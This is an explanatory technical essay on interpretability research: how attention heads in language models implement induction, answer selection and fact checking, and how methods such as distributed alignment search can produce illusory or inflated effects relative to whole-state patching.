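Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the model does this in two steps. In the first, features at the first "Sally" that represent a first name interact with features at the preceding "Aunt" that represent a title before a name. The heads involved copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which then contains a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. In the second step, other heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

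The researchers tested the second step by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the selected heads' computation of attention scores. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer through the attention pattern.

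To get this result, Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by attending to "Sally" instead. When they held the patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. A researcher who changes a single head and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that its pattern was irrelevant. Holding the other patterns fixed makes the head's contribution easier to see, but prevents any compensation that would occur in an ordinary run.

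The multiple-choice example asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B". The heads that carry the letter to the answer position attend to tokens with a feature for correct answers. Part of the attention score comes from a constant term in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. This tendency is stronger when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

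Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the correct-answer feature in the keys of option B and, in further runs, adding it to the keys of option A or C. They report that the results support the mechanism. But the explanation begins with a feature that already marks 1945 as correct, and they could trace that feature only in outline because the parts that the autoencoders failed to reproduce hid its inputs from other tokens. They also caution that their names for heads describe only what a head does in one prompt.

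### When attention makes the comparison

In another example, the relation between two words first appears as an attention score. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and in a second prompt whether it is red. The model answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. They had expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

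Instead, two sets of heads attended from the colour word back to "banana". Concordance heads attend more strongly when the features of the two words fit together, and discordance heads when they don't. The features at "banana" were broadly similar in the two prompts, with no difference that clearly explained the answers, but different heads read them. Concordance heads turn what they copy into a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads turn it into one for statements that don't fit.

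In the prompt about a yellow banana, the researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using features for numbers that differ by 5. Kamath and colleagues consider their account preliminary and don't yet know how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

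If the account is right, a linear test at the colour word may detect whether the statement is true when applied to the layers after these heads, but not to the layers before them. The model had both words earlier, but it compared them using a query at one position and a key at another.

### Finding the directions from the weights

QK attributions depend on the features that a sparse autoencoder happens to learn. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, take candidate directions from the head's own weights instead. They also build the competition between positions into the quantity that they explain. If a head can read $n$ positions, they define its relative attention to position $j$ as

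$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \ne j} s_{il}$$

Relative attention is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. For the scores (2, 1, 0) in the three-token example, it is 1.5, 0 and −1.5. A contribution that raises all scores equally cancels out, as it does in the softmax. Unlike the softmax, it is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into a sum of contributions.

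Franco and Crovella show that a position with more than the average weight of $1/n$ always has positive relative attention, but a position with positive relative attention can have less than the average weight. For example, with scores of 2, 5, 0 and 0, the first position has a relative attention of 0.33 but a weight of only 0.047, because nearly all the weight goes to the second. The measure captures only part of the competition between positions because it compares a score with the average of the others, which can be low even when one of them is high.

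The directions come from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple products. For the matrix $W_{QK}$, each product reads one direction $u_r$ at the reading position and one direction $v_r$ at the other. Relative attention then becomes

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i \cdot u_r)\,\big((x_j - \bar{x}) \cdot v_r\big)$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the strength of each product and $\bar{x}$ is the average vector of the competing positions. Franco and Crovella select the smallest set of products that accounts for the total. They then find the smallest set of earlier heads and feed-forward blocks that wrote the relevant parts of $x_i$ and $x_j$.

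The selected sets of directions were consistently small. Intervening on them changed the models' performance, even though the residual vectors pointed in almost the same direction before and after (their cosine similarity was very high). A small part of a vector can therefore have a large effect through attention, and a researcher who looked only at the overall change in the vector would underestimate that effect. The method also found signals that create attention sinks in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B.

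It works on a single prompt, without a second text to swap from or a sparse autoencoder. However, its directions have no labels, so the researcher learns which earlier components made the head attend to a position but still has to find out what information they wrote. The smallest set may also leave out contributions that cancel. If three directions contribute 5, 4 and −4, the first alone accounts for the total of 5. The explanation then omits the direction that lowers the score, although removing that direction would make the head attend to the position more strongly.

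## Can a linear test create an attention effect that the network does not have?

A linear swap can also succeed when it should fail, changing the answer as the causal model predicts but through a mechanism that the network does not use on ordinary texts. In some cases, the swap makes later attention heads read from different positions, although swapping in the source run's full state at the same site would not.

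### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The input affects the output only through the third neuron.

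Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). A researcher swaps along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve the third neuron. The part of the difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected first neuron to change the dormant second neuron from 0 to 2, although no input moves that neuron away from 0.

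Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. In a typical text, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model has to supply the recipient, "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in 2023 that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the last position that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers, called name movers, use this signal in their queries to attend to the other name and copy it.

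The signal therefore acts through attention. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for it along a single direction at the last position, first in the residual stream after layer 8 and then in layer 8's feed-forward block, which seemed to play no significant part in the task. That block expands the residual vector into 3,072 hidden numbers, then uses a matrix to reduce them to 768. The matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so a change confined to those dimensions doesn't affect the block's output.

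The base and source texts differed only in the order of the names, and a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap lowered the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100 per cent, the two names are equally likely on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in log odds | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
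| Feed-forward block, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on a component that can't affect the output by itself. The swap also made the block write a strong signal along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, where it wrote only a weak one without the swap. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the part that the name movers ignore was removed, and the researchers consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the network's computation.

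### A reply, and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the direction of the third neuron is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the neuron that carries the signal fails the test.

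This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap. But the rescaled direction here is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and swapping along it gives exactly 5, so the third neuron passes. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because its connected part points the same way. We therefore can't use the small network to show that the test separates good directions from illusory ones, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, the output of the block has 768 dimensions instead of one, and the test gave clearly different results for the two places.

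Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2 per cent accuracy as a failure to find any structure, since the model solves more than 90 per cent of the examples. Their own runs gave similar accuracies, about 4 per cent in the feed-forward block and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They note that the log odds can halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but the average odds here are about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the log odds cuts them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so three effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

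A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may have been fitted only to produce one particular answer.

The two groups mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what to call them. In the three-neuron network, a swap along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by −4, which exactly cancels the +4 from $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. One could say that the first two neurons hold the input twice, with opposite effects. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this kind as latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation, but they think strong features that cancel almost perfectly are unlikely to be common. They found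 an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. This is good evidence that training did not create the pathway, but it doesn't show whether researchers should count it as part of the network.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole residual vector that contains it. The direction lowers the log odds by 140.7 per cent, and the whole vector lowers them by 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

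Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states at a site, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds $z$, which gives how fast $z$ changes as the state moves in each direction. To first order, meaning that we treat $z$ as linear over the distance of the swap, the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. A swap along one direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ to the state, so its effect is

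$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the parts of $\Delta$ along them add up to $\Delta$. Their effects therefore add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_k e(d_k) \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

One part exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts together move the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two dimensions, in which $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$:

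| What is swapped | Added to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole difference | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The source text changes only the first coordinate. The learned part also raises the second by 0.354, which increases the output further, and the rest would lower that coordinate by the same amount. The larger effect does not show that the direction isolates the variable better, since the state really changes along (1, 0), and that direction has an effect of exactly 1.

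If we change the gradient to $w = (0, 1)$, the whole swap has no effect because the output ignores the first coordinate. A swap along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. The first coordinate is now disconnected and the second is dormant, as in the illusion. Neither case requires a non-linear alignment map. The freedom of such maps is a separate source of false positives.

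For one pair of texts, the best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between them is $\theta$, its effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the last vector before the output, where swapping the whole state gives exactly the total effect. In tasks with two possible answers, the median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a factor of 3.3. DAS went much of the way. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, it exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task.

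### How a learned direction draws attention

The researchers compared DAS, using one direction per site, with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites inside six models of up to a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 sites, or about 90 per cent, and the median excess at those sites was 0.14 of the total effect.

They then repeated the swaps with frozen attention, giving every later head the attention patterns of the unaltered base run. This removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS but left 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. So most of what DAS added depended on changing where later heads read, while whole-state patching acted mainly by other means. Freezing only the patterns of the last position removed 43% of the excess.

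Freezing the weights also removes their interaction with changed values, so some of the 0.58 may depend on changed values too.

For example, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source text is the same except that its adjective and verb are negative. At "cherished" in layer 10, swapping in the whole state from the source text produces only 0.09 of the total effect, while swapping only the learned direction produces 0.86. Freezing attention reduces the learned direction's effect to 0.09, about the same as the whole state's.

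When the source is negative, patching along the learned direction makes the last word attend more to the verb, for example in one head of layer 12. Patching in the whole state from the source run does not change this attention. In the training run examined, the same direction lowered the attention when the source was positive, and it then moved the answer by only 0.03 of the total effect. A sentiment variable that worked by overwriting the old value should work for both positive and negative sources.

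The geometry is the same as for the output, with an attention score in place of the log odds. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's score for a position with respect to the state there. To first order, the whole state changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, but the best single direction changes it by

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(a \cdot \Delta + \|a\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

Suppose the head gives the position a weight of 0.01, and the difference $\Delta$ between the two texts' states there is perpendicular to $a$. Swapping the whole state leaves the weight at 0.01. If the product of the lengths of $a$ and $\Delta$ is 12, swapping only the component along the direction halfway between them raises the score by 6. The weight becomes 0.80, so the head copies mostly from a position that had almost no weight before.

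This calculation explains how a swap can draw attention but not where this will happen. It covers only the first layer that reads the altered state. In the movie review, no head in that layer raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02, and the clear rise came in later layers. Across sites, the calculation also predicted the share of the effect that runs through attention no better than simple measures such as the original attention weight.

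The share of the DAS effect that freezing removes also varies with the task. It was 57 to 72 per cent, depending on the model, in tasks that require a word like "no" before "ever" or that test the gap left by a question word, but only 16 to 26 per cent for subject-verb agreement. At the last position of the last layer, freezing removes nothing because no attention follows.

### What the training objective rewards

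DAS usually learns its direction with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the model is as confident in that answer as it was on the source text.

Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this loss. At the last vector, they penalised the squared distance between the learned effect and each pair's total effect, and the effect DAS learned was a median of 3.0 per cent away from the total. Inside the network, using the total effect as the target still produced an excess, because most sites contribute only part of that effect. When the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, the learned effects followed it closely, with a slope of 0.91.

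The comparison shows that the size of a DAS effect depends on the loss as well as on the network. It is not evidence that the method's new direction is the right one, because the method only reached the number it was trained to reach. An effect can also exceed the whole-state effect without training. With one group of tasks left out, the average difference between the two classes of text gave 0.88 of the summed whole-state effect, the average gradient gave 0.93, and the direction halfway between them gave 2.11.

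This affects published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching, and CausalGym presents this as a strength of DAS. When Tanyel and Ayvaz recreated the results in six models, the gap consisted of effects that patching the whole state at the same sites did not produce.

IIA can also show the excess, but not reliably. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of them. When whole-state patching already gets every pair right, DAS can't be more accurate, even if it moves the log odds further.

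### Activations that no text produces

A swap combines parts of two runs, so the result may be a vector that the network never computes on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measured this for DAS, patching along an average difference, and sparse autoencoders. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. This happened even with methods that change behaviour as intended.

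A departure from natural activations can be harmless. In the three-neuron network, replacing only the first neuron's value turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 1), which no input produces, but the output stays 1. The illusory swap produces (3, 2, 1), which no input produces either, and it changes the output. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the paper calls departures like the second one pernicious because they activate hidden pathways. Distance from natural activations does not by itself distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones.

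The length of the vector also doesn't show whether a swap has created an unusual combination. The vector (3, 2, 1) is shorter than the source vector (5, 0, 5), and a DAS swap never changes the base state by more than a whole-state swap would. Swapping whole states at only some positions can also create unusual combinations, like the mixture of two texts in Pythia-410m.

### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report every learned effect next to the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. The researcher measures the whole-state effect in two ways, by swapping the site alone and by finding how much the site adds when another part of the sentence is swapped in the same layer. The larger value becomes the reference, to allow for sites that matter only in combination. The researcher then divides the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly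 above 1, the researcher should attribute the excess to the learned direction and not treat it as stronger evidence about the site. If the reference is not clearly above zero, a learned effect is no evidence that the network uses the site. In every case, the researcher repeats the swap with frozen attention.

Here are their results for the movie review and one similar text about a doctor, as shares of the total effect:

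| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last vector | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor text) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the learned effects are no larger than the full state's effect. At "cherished", nearly all of the effect is in excess of the full state's, and that excess occurs only when attention changes. The result for "very" shows that a swap can also create an effect that does not depend on changed attention, at a site where the full state has almost no effect. This result is unusually large, since the median DAS effect across the 4,300 sites of this kind was 0.04.

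The check needs no further training and at most five runs with a swap for each pair of texts. Its reference includes at most one other part of the sentence, so it can miss an effect that needs three parts together. The study is a preprint, and it tested base models without instruction tuning, with only one direction per site inside the network.

The check also measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction changes the output by 4, the same as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a ratio of 1.14 (140.7 / 123.6), which would suggest an excess. To know whether a direction belongs to the network's own computation, a researcher therefore also has to find out which components write to it and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream, where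 the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the direction and the name movers read from it.
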